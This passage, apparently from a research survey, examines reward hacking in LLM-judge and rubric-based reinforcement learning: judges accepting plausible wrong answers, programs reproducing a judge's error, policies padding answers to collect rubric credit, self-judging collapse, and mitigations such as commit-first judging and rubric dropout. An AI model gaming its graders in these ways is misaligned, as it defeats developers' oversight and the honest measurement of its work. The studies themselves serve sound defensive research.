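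Training against the panel raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41 to 73 percent. For Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, the share rose from 56 to 85 percent. Zhou attributes this to all these judges responding to how plausible an answer looks. A policy that makes its errors more plausible pushes every judge toward accepting them, and no voting rule helps if each extra vote in favor can only make acceptance more likely.

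### Making the judge answer first

Even when told to solve the problem itself before grading and to reject the answer if unsure, a judge still accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers.

Zhou's remedy, which Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, named *commit-first judging*, is stricter about the order of the steps:

1. The judge writes its own final answer in a fixed format, before making any comparison.
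2. It compares this answer with the policy's.
3. The policy's answer passes only if the two match.

In the café example, once the judge has written 570, an answer of 594 will fail no matter how persuasive its reasoning is.

With this procedure, the false-positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012, even though the policy's answer was in the judge's input throughout. Hiding the answer until the judge had finished gave about the same rate on the full test set, and 97 percent of correct answers still passed.

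The rate is low because a judge that reaches its answer independently can pass a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate. Qwen3-4B solved 93 percent of these problems as a judge, so its false-positive rate could be at most 7 percent. The judge that was merely told to solve the problem had a rate ten times that, which suggests that the answer in front of it had influenced its solution.

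Zhou attributes the whole improvement to the commitment. But when the experiment was repeated with a Gemma policy, the judge that solved the problems blind had its reasoning mode on and could write 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write 256. The extra room to reason may account for part of the difference in that experiment.

The procedure also works as a training reward. Over two rounds of self-play with the blind version, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy had stopped getting wrong answers past the judge, but its accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

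Developers have been slow to adopt the remedy. Gozel examined the default judges in eight widely used evaluation frameworks and found 24 that could use commit-first judging. None did, and nine were told to work through the problem with the answer already in view.

### Questions the judge cannot solve

A judge that writes its own answer before grading can grade only as well as it can solve the task. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared solving and judging ability in 11 models on 21 tasks and found them only weakly related under ordinary judging. When judges used their own answers as references, the correlation rose by 0.35 on average, so this method suits strong solvers better than weak ones.

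*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) separates the questions a judge could answer from those it couldn't. The table shows how well GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with human graders' verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it could answer | Questions it could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| An answer written by a person | 0.59 | 0.67 |

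On the questions GPT-4o couldn't answer, its own reference was almost worthless, while a human one more than tripled the agreement.

A wrong commitment can do harm under optimization. Gozel had one model write 96 short programs for each task over 12 rounds, with the best two from each round as the starting point for the next. Half of the score used to select programs came from tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate, hidden set of tests measured whether the programs were correct.

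One task was to merge intervals that touch. In two runs with an ordinary judge, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests. The winning program also merged intervals that didn't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge found the faulty line, described what it did, and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. With commit-first judging, neither run had any programs that scored highly but failed the hidden tests.

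On another task, parsing durations, the judge's own solution was wrong. The number of highly scored failures rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. In one of the two runs, the programs ended with a hidden-test score of 0.667, the same as the judge's solution, apparently because the search had learned to reproduce the judge's mistake.

Gozel recommends testing beforehand whether the judge can solve the task, which costs pennies. Opus 4.8 failed the duration task in all three attempts, as the bad outcome would suggest, but it solved the interval task only once in three. Since the judge committed to a single solution per run, the two clean runs may have been partly luck. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved the interval task every time and, as an ordinary judge, was fooled by only 4 of 96 programs, so price is evidently a poor guide to which judge is safe.

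### Tasks without a single right answer

Commit-first judging also works only if the judge's answer and the policy's can match. If the query asks for a story about an egg, the two stories will differ even if both are excellent. Gozel therefore left subjective tasks out of the audit, and Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future research.

Showing the judge a good example, without requiring answers to match it, can also make its judgments worse. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports that a reference answer helped judges on questions with one right answer but hurt them on news summaries. When a judge could already see the article, adding a correct reference summary undid 82 percent of the gain in precision from seeing the article. Presumably the judge counted acceptable differences from the reference as errors.

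The judge could also commit to something looser than an answer, such as a list of points to look for, but one experiment gives a reason for caution. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026), judges wrote down criteria and evidence, then had to choose between two answers from those notes alone. Their agreement with human preferences was 4 to 6 percentage points lower than that of judges that wrote notes and chose in one step. The judges had seen the answers when they wrote the notes, so this didn't test committing beforehand, but it does suggest that judges assess open-ended work less well when they can't reread it.

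### When the policy is its own judge

In *self-rewarding training*, the policy grades its own answers and learns from the grades, as in Zhou's self-play. Developers like this because it needs no separate judge or human labels. But each update to the policy also changes the judge, so the standard can shift even if the answers stay the same.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, trained a policy that graded its own answers against a separate rubric for each prompt. Over 400 training steps, its score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent. They call the failure *always-yes collapse*, because the model comes to approve nearly every answer on every criterion. When an unchanging copy of the initial policy graded the answers instead, the score after 200 steps was 73.8 percent. That judge was too weak to improve the policy, but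 it didn't make it worse.

To stabilize the self-judging version, Dash and colleagues also trained the model on correctly labeled verdicts and penalized it for marking criteria as met in answers that had failed overall. The score then rose to 77.0 percent in 100 steps. A separate judge with 20 billion parameters did better, reaching 82.4 percent after 200 steps. A small amount of correctly labeled data may be enough to prevent collapse. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), accuracy fell sharply late in a long self-evaluation run while the reward kept rising, and giving the evaluator the known answer on 1 percent of prompts prevented this.

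### From improvement to collapse

Self-rewarding training sometimes works, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines what determines whether it does. The main experiments used questions about safety. In each of three rounds, the model wrote five answers per question, labeled each one safe or unsafe, and was trained with DPO on the resulting pairs. GPT-5 served as the gold judge.

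They define *self-reward fidelity* as the probability that the model's verdict $r_\theta$ agrees with the gold judge's verdict $o$ on an answer from the current policy $\pi_\theta$:

$$F(\theta) = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r_\theta(x,y) = o(x,y) \,\big].$$

Fidelity can fall because the judge gets worse, or because the policy moves toward answers the judge was never good at grading. A developer can estimate fidelity from a few hundred gold verdicts.

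Llama-3.1-8B started with a fidelity of 84.8 percent, and training raised its share of good answers from 89.9 to 92.2 percent. Llama-3.2-3B started at 71.8 percent, and its share of good answers fell from 88.6 to 45.4 percent, although no one had altered its verdicts. Because these are different models, Zhu and colleagues then varied fidelity within Llama-3.1-8B by flipping some of its verdicts in the first round. Three rounds of training raised the share of good answers by 0.3 points when fidelity started at 80.6 percent, but lowered it by 6.1 points at 76.3 percent and by 13.3 points at 72.1 percent. The change from improvement to decline therefore happened within a few points of fidelity. In Llama-3.2-3B it happened at about 75 to 77 percent, so the threshold is not the same for every model.

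Bad labels would harm any policy, so Zhu and colleagues ran a control with a frozen judge to separate this harm from the effect of a changing judge. Both versions started with the same update, including the same flipped verdicts. After that, one kept grading itself with its current weights, while the other used a frozen copy of the initial model as its judge. The table shows the change in the share of good answers after the shared update, in percentage points.

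| Fidelity in the first round | Judge changes with the policy | Frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | −1.6 | about 0 |
| 76.3% | −7.2 | about 0 |
| 72.1% | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 67.8% | −9.2 | −0.4 |
| 17.0% | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1 percent, the total loss was 13.3 points, so the corrupted update accounted for only about half a point. Nearly all the damage came later, as the altered judge produced worse labels and training on them altered it further. The judge changes as a side effect of training because it shares its weights with the policy. DPO holds the verdicts fixed while it computes an update, so it doesn't directly reward a more lenient judge.

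A frozen judge removes this feedback, but a policy can still learn to exploit it, as Gao and colleagues found with fixed reward models.

Zhu and colleagues also showed that short text added before the query can raise the model's grades for itself without improving its answers.

### Shielding the judge from the policy's updates

Their defense lets the judge keep changing, but more slowly. At the start of each round, it takes 16 fixed question–answer pairs and computes, for each, the direction in which a small change to the weights would most affect the model's preference for "safe" over "unsafe". During training, it halves the part of every update that lies along these directions and leaves the rest alone. If $\Delta$ is the proposed update and the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the 16 directions, the model receives

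$$\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\, Q Q^{\top} \Delta.$$

The method needs no correct verdicts and adds about 2.4 percent to the training time.

The table gives the percentage of good answers after three rounds. For the rows marked "hard to judge", Zhu and colleagues picked training questions on which the model's verdicts differed most from GPT-5's.

| Model and training questions | Start | No defense | With defense | Frozen judge |
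|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 89.9 | 92.2 | 91.9 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hard to judge | 89.9 | 74.5 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, hard to judge | 86.6 | | 81.7 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary | 88.6 | 45.4 | 84.4 | |

The defense prevents most of the damage and does little harm when training was going well anyway. Whether it works better than simply freezing the judge is less clear, since each wins one of the two comparisons on hard-to-judge questions and they nearly tie on ordinary ones. Each result comes from a single run. In the last three rows, every version ends below where it started, so the developer would have done better not to train.

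Zhu and colleagues checked what the defense removes against gold verdicts that the defense never uses. On hard-to-judge questions, 76 percent of the removed part of the updates (measured by squared size) would have made Llama-3.1-8B a worse judge. On ordinary questions, 40 percent would have made it worse and 45 percent better. The 16 pairs show which changes affect the judge's verdicts, but telling the good changes from the bad requires knowing the right verdicts.

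## Rubrics written separately for each query

Commit-first judging doesn't work for open-ended queries, but a developer can still have a rubric written for each query, which sets the standard before the policy writes anything. Rubrics are also the most explicit way to make a reward depend on the query, because people can compare two rubrics to see how the standard changes, which they can't do by looking at a reward model's weights.

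In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) contrast rubrics with a constitution, a set of principles that applies to every query. In their notation, a constitution is a distribution $P(\mathcal{R})$ over possible criteria, and the rubric for a query $x$ comes from $P(\mathcal{R} \mid x)$. Most methods write one rubric per query and keep it fixed. Shan and Shao compare exploiting such a rubric to overfitting a single estimate.

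### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, introduced the version on which much later work builds. A strong language model reads each query along with a reference answer and writes criteria $c_1, \dots, c_k$ with weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$. During training, a judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

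$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

A rubric whose only criterion is that the final answer matches a known solution is equivalent to the ordinary check for math problems. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A fourth kind, the pitfall, describes a likely mistake, and an answer gets 0.9 for avoiding it.

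They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on about 20,000 medical queries and as many science queries, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the best rubric method, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave one rating. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, this method scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, than training on a single overall rating that the same judge gave without a rubric. The explicit weighted share did slightly worse than the best method. A fixed list of general criteria also did worse, so writing criteria for each query helped.

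GPT-4o-mini also graded the benchmark, so some of the gain may come from answers that suit that grader. The gain was 7 percent on a multiple-choice science test, where grading requires little judgment.

### Grading three answers by hand

One query in the medical data is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. In the reference answer, his total bicarbonate deficit is 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for such doses), but the recommended dose is only about 150 mEq because correcting the whole deficit quickly is risky.

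The table shows how three invented answers score on the published criteria, using the weights from the experiments. The short answer recommends 150 mEq and explains why the dose shouldn't be higher. The long correct answer adds the formula, the arithmetic and a discussion of the patient's blood values. The last answer has much of the same extra material but recommends all 780 mEq and warns about the risks.

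| Criterion | Weight | Short, correct | Long, correct | Long, wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the deficit | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Explains why to correct only part of the deficit | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation of 780 mEq, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Works in the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
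| Notes that the deficit is severe | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 5.3 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| Reward | | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The answer with the wrong dose, more than five times the reference, outscores the short correct one because it meets more of the listed criteria. Of its points, 0.7 come from repeating numbers already in the query. The long correct answer could add three paragraphs of false claims about the causes of acidosis and keep its perfect score, because no criterion covers those claims.

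All of this assumes that the judge gives credit for a criterion only when an answer meets every part of it. The fourth criterion has two parts, and the answer with the wrong dose satisfies only the first. If the judge gives that answer credit anyway, its reward rises from 0.55 to 0.68.

### Credit for unmet criteria

A rubric reward can therefore go wrong because the judge credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric omits something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their formula also allows negative weights for flaws, and awards $|w_j|$ when the flaw is absent, but every criterion in their training data had a positive weight.

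They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science queries, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference between the training reward and the panel's reward must come from the judges. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92 percent in both fields.

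To follow the judge's mistakes through training, they compared checkpoints 25 steps apart. At each one, they took the criteria that the judge had newly credited and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. They call this the *exploitation rate*.

| Training judge | Medical queries | Science queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
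| gpt-oss-120b | Stayed within 15–21% | Stayed within 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of the policy's apparent new successes. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points, so a more capable policy didn't avoid the problem.

HealthBench scores, which GPT-4.1 graded, are consistent with this. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200, then fell to 27.7. With gpt-oss-120b, it reached 31.9 percent and hardly declined. But when Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with human experts, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the 15 to 28 percent of credits that the panel rejected in the gpt-oss-120b runs may therefore be reasonable disagreements.

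A language model sorted all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36 percent, the judge had credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, as in the bicarbonate example. In 35 percent, it had credited a point that the answer only implied or left unsupported, and in 29 percent it had accepted a related idea in place of the exact one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions were nearly the same and hardly changed during training. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones should help with the largest group. These mistakes may also partly explain why query-specific rubrics did not fix the problem with the non-reasoning judges at Meta and Yale.

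### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three large models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric $C$ into the policy's own instructions and let it write answers. They then compared how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\big],$$

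where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. This *self-internalization gap* is normally negative. It moves toward zero as the policy learns to write, from the query alone, what it would have written with the rubric in front of it.

Across the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. GPT-4o-mini's own reward kept rising until the end or nearly the end, and never indicated when to stop.

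In the same experiment, the panel scored the untrained policy's answers to medical queries at 0.75 when the policy could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with GPT-4o-mini never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The policy could already write most of what the criteria required, and its main difficulty was guessing which points they would cover.

### What the rubric leaves out

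A better judge doesn't help with qualities that no criterion mentions. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the original policy and the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b, the stronger judge, on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4 percent without it. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

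| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is the makeup of the rubrics, which had about 26 criteria per query. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2 percent of the weight, and more than half of that went to specific statements of fact. Criteria against errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6 percent. This imbalance is hard to avoid, because someone writing a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it could be wrong, bloated or irrelevant.

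During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, and for safety disclaimers alone from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. For criteria against errors and unwanted content, the share met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. As answers to a given prompt met more presence criteria, they made more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false did not change. The policy seems to have gained reward by saying more, with about the same reliability. This evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly by training a policy on rubrics with different weights.

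The 78.4 percent figure also depends on the judging instructions. Models judging without a rubric were instructed to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. This standard is sensible for medicine, but it favors the original policy's shorter answers.

The effect was much weaker on HealthBench conversations. The overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02, and the models chose the original policy in 57 percent of the cases they could decide, while scores under the physicians' rubrics rose. The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size varies a lot with the queries.

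### Rubrics by models and by people

Most training rubrics come from language models, which may not know what matters for a query. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers in which the worse one often looks better because it is longer, neater or more confident. Human experts wrote a rubric for each query without seeing the answers. The table shows how often judges picked the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they generated, and with the experts' rubric.

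| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Some judges score below the 50 percent that guessing would give, because the pairs are deliberately misleading. All seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own. Generating more rubrics for the same query didn't help. Of five generation methods, the best recovered 54 percent of the human criteria. Between 54 and 76 percent of the generated criteria matched no human one. Zhang and colleagues count these as hallucinations, though a criterion can be reasonable even if the experts left it out.

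Human and generated rubrics differ most clearly on requests that nobody can fulfill as stated. One user asked for generic Java code to convert SQL queries into MongoDB queries in all cases. The human rubric required the answer to admit that covering every case is unrealistic and to state which cases it handles. The generated rubric required the code to use a particular library and handle all cases. Using the generated rubric, the judge preferred code that falsely claimed to be complete over an honest answer with a limited scope.

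Another user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but didn't give an interest rate. The human-written rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the generated one rewarded correct arithmetic with an assumed rate. A policy trained on generated rubrics like these would learn to claim completeness and invent missing facts, even if the judge applied every criterion perfectly.

Gunjal and colleagues found a much smaller gap between human and generated rubrics than *RubricBench* did. They trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench queries and tested them on 1,000 others. Policies trained with physicians' rubrics scored 34.8 percent, compared with 35.9 percent for rubrics a model wrote from a reference answer and 32.0 percent for rubrics it wrote from the query alone. A reference answer evidently supplies much of what the model would otherwise miss. The generators in *RubricBench*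 had no reference answers, and its pairs were chosen to be hard, so its gap is probably larger than a developer would see on ordinary queries.

Models can also misapply a good rubric. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the human-written rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge model identified one answer as failing this requirement but still chose it for its better explanation.

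### Rubrics written after the answer

One way to get more specific criteria is to show the rubric's author the answer. The rubric then becomes $R(x,y)$, and the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{c \in R(x,y)} w_c\, c(x,y)}{\sum_{c \in R(x,y)} w_c}.$$

The answer $y$ now affects both the verdicts and the list of criteria. A policy can raise this reward by meeting more criteria or by writing answers that lead to easier criteria.

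In *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a rubric for each pair of question and answer. Another uses each criterion in the rubric to score the answer, explain the score, suggest a change and rewrite the answer. Human raters found these rubrics more relevant than a fixed checklist (3.97 against 3.33 out of 5) and slightly more thorough (4.24 against 4.03).

This design is sensible for giving feedback, because criteria that fit the answer can identify its particular faults, but it would carry a risk as a reward. Some criteria check whether the answer's steps agree with one another and lead to its conclusion, and the café answer of 594 could fully satisfy them. The more of these criteria the rubric includes, the less the wrong result would lower the score. Du and colleagues trained their models only on worked examples and never trained a policy against the scores, so the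 risk is inferred from the design, and no experiment has shown a policy exploiting it.

Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, did use such a rubric as a reward. They trained agents on AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps in which a task can take dozens of steps. For each task, the policy makes six attempts. A judge, GPT-5.4, proposes criteria from the instruction, extends the list after reading each attempt, and merges the results into one rubric for the whole group. It marks each criterion as passed, failed or not applicable, and training discards any criterion that no attempt failed. With $p$ passes and $f$ failures, the reward is

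$$R = \frac{p-f}{p+f}.$$

The policy can influence this reward by affecting which criteria its attempts suggest and which criteria apply. For example, an attempt that passes seven criteria and fails three about reading through a long list page by page gets a reward of 0.4. If it had never opened the list, those three criteria would not apply and it would get 1.0, unless another criterion penalized the omission. The shared rubric gives some protection, since one attempt can't remove criteria that came from the instruction or from the other attempts. But all six attempts come from the same policy, so a habit they share could shape the whole rubric.

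Gandhi and colleagues found no sign that this happened. They measured real success with AppWorld's own tests, which they did not use to train this policy. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Training | Ordinary test tasks | Harder test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 49.7 |
| Reward from AppWorld's tests | 80.0 | 59.9 |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1 | 60.5 |
| DRACO | 85.3 | 61.5 |

DRACO also uses the judge's verdicts to decide which steps to credit, and on the ordinary tasks most of its advantage over the fixed rubric appeared only with both features. The trained policy's attempts also passed 91 percent of the criteria in the fixed rubric, which it had never trained on. We would expect a lower pass rate there if the policy had been steering the judge toward easy criteria.

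But the runs lasted only 100 steps, and many tasks graded with such rubrics have no tests like AppWorld's. Shan and Shao warn that updating a rubric and a policy together can create feedback loops in which the criteria drift. A developer could watch for this by regularly rescoring the policy's answers against a rubric written from the query alone. The developer could also grade each answer only on criteria drawn from the query and from other answers.

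### Dropping criteria at random

Two groups have proposed countermeasures for ordinary rubrics, which depend only on the query. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, start from the observation that a fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every step. Their method removes a random subset of the criteria each time. If $m_j$ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that goes, the reward is

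$$\tilde{r}(x,y;m) = \frac{\sum_j m_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j m_j w_j}.$$

At least three criteria always stay, and all answers in a GRPO group face the same ones, so their rewards remain comparable.

In the bicarbonate example, if one step drops the criteria on the formula, the calculation and the patient's values, the short correct answer scores 0.90 and the one with the wrong dose scores 0.41. If another step drops the criteria on the dose, the partial correction and the severity, the scores are 0.27 and 0.79. The ranking flips from step to step, but averaged over steps, training still favors the same answer as the full rubric does. Yang, Guo and colleagues show that dropout leaves the expected advantage unchanged apart from its scale, before GRPO's standardization. Dropout also adds noise, mostly for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. They present this as motivation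 for the method, not as an established explanation of why it works.

Qwen3 models were trained on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the gold judge on benchmarks with different queries and rubrics, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. With ordinary training, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score on medicine peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72 percent. The table shows average gold scores over steps 400 to 600.

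| Policy | Medicine: none, 30%, 50% dropped | Science: none, 30%, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2, 29.2, 30.1 | 50.4, 56.8, 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2, 23.9, 26.2 | 41.6, 47.0, 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3, 18.0, 16.3 | 34.4, 36.8, 37.8 |

Dropout improves scores in nearly every case, by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, and needs no extra calls to the judge. But scores still decline. The 8-billion-parameter model's science score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with ordinary training, and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, well above anything in the table. A developer needs a gold judge or something like the self-internalization gap to know when to stop, and dropout is most useful when neither is available.

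Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates, because any copy that remains can still reward the same trick. If each criterion is dropped independently half the time, three copies are all dropped only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, so all three are dropped half the time. At the same dropout rate, Block Dropout raised the gold score more than independent dropout did. Neither version can penalize an error that no criterion covers.

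### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find the missing criteria in advance. The penalties of Baldo and colleagues respond to tricks that a policy has already learned. The newer method, RubricArmor, has a language model look for them before training starts:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should pass every criterion but fail the task, and names the defect.
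2. If the answer does get full marks, a quality judge that can't see the rubric checks whether the defect is real and serious.
3. A repairer revises the rubric, and the revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria.

The cycle runs up to seven times and stops early after three rounds without a revision. In a simple example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the city's location.

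Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs. The repaired rubrics ranked 77.1 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics written directly from the query and 74.0 percent for the best rival method. When the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, accuracy was 71.7 percent, so the concrete bad answers matter. On one benchmark the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so the improvement didn't come from longer lists.

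They then trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 real user queries. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.9 percent before training, 30.2 with direct rubrics, 32.4 with the best alternative and 33.6 with RubricArmor. RubricArmor still led after corrections for length and style, so padding is an unlikely explanation. These results are only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because they didn't track a gold score against the training reward as Yang, Guo and colleagues did.

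The same language model also plays every role except the judge that applies the criteria. If the model fails to recognize that a request is infeasible, it won't exploit this as the attacker or detect it as the quality judge.

The search also has a narrower gap, because it counts an attack only if the bad answer gets full marks. GRPO compares answers within a group, so a bad answer only needs to outscore the others. In the bicarbonate example, the answer with the wrong dose earns 0.55, so RubricArmor would not count it, even though training would reward it more than the short correct answer. Adding a criterion, worth 1.0, against recommending the full 780 mEq would reverse their order, with 0.57 for the short answer and 0.46 for the wrong one. To find such cases, the attacker would have to look for bad answers that outscore good ones.

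## Conversations in which the policy shapes the next query

Rubrics, judges and reward models usually grade an answer to a prompt that already exists. In a conversation, however, the user's next message depends on the policy's last reply. A policy trained on whole conversations can therefore raise its reward both by answering well and by leading the user to send messages whose answers score highly. How much this steering raises the reward depends on the prompt-dependent offset, which is the amount a reward model adds equally to the scores of all answers to one prompt.

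### Why the offset is harmless for single replies

Take any function $c(x)$ of the prompt and define $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, prove that $r$ and $r'$ imply the same preferences and the same best policy. For preferences, the offset drops out of the difference:

$$\sigma\big(r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2)\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) + c(x) - r(x,y_2) - c(x)\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

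Every comparison has the same probability under both reward models, so their loss is the same and no amount of such data can favor one over the other. Under the KL-penalized objective, the best policy is

$$\pi'(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, e^{c(x)/\beta}}{\sum_{z} \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)\, e^{r(x,z)/\beta}\, e^{c(x)/\beta}} = \pi^*(y \mid x),$$

because the factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$ is the same for every answer and cancels. In GRPO, all the answers in a group respond to the same prompt, so the group's mean rises by $c(x)$ too:

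$$A'_i = r_i + c(x) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\big(r_g + c(x)\big) = A_i.$$

The group's standard deviation doesn't change either, so the original version of GRPO, which divides by it, gives the same result.

The network uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learned from other prompts sets the offset for this one. The offset therefore isn't random, although the comparisons don't determine it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that offsets can be informative, but if one is wrong, nothing in the training data corrects it.

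### When the reply determines the next prompt

Suppose the policy answers a prompt $x_1$ with $y_1$, the user responds, and the policy answers the longer prompt $x_2$ with $y_2$. The prompt $x_2$ contains $x_1$, $y_1$ and the user's new message. If the reward for the conversation is the sum of the two scores, the offset changes it to

$$R' = r(x_1,y_1) + r(x_2,y_2) + c(x_1) + c(x_2).$$

All the rollouts (sampled conversations) in a GRPO group start from $x_1$, so $c(x_1)$ still cancels. But they reach different second prompts, and the advantage of rollout $i$ becomes

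$$A'_i = A_i + c\big(x_2^{(i)}\big) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} c\big(x_2^{(g)}\big).$$

Training now favors rollouts that reach a prompt with an above-average offset, even if their replies are no better.

For example, a user asks how to boil an egg so that the yolk stays runny. The policy correctly answers six minutes, then asks how large the eggs are in half of the group's rollouts and says goodbye in the other half. The table uses invented scores to compare two reward models. Model B is identical to Model A except that it adds 3 points to every reply to a thank-you message.

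| | Asks about the eggs | Says goodbye |
|---|---|---|
| Score of first reply | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| User's next message | "Large, straight from the fridge" | "Thanks!" |
| Score of second reply, Model A | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Score of second reply, Model B | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Total, Model A | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Total, Model B | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Advantage, Model A | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Advantage, Model B | −1.0 | +1.0 |

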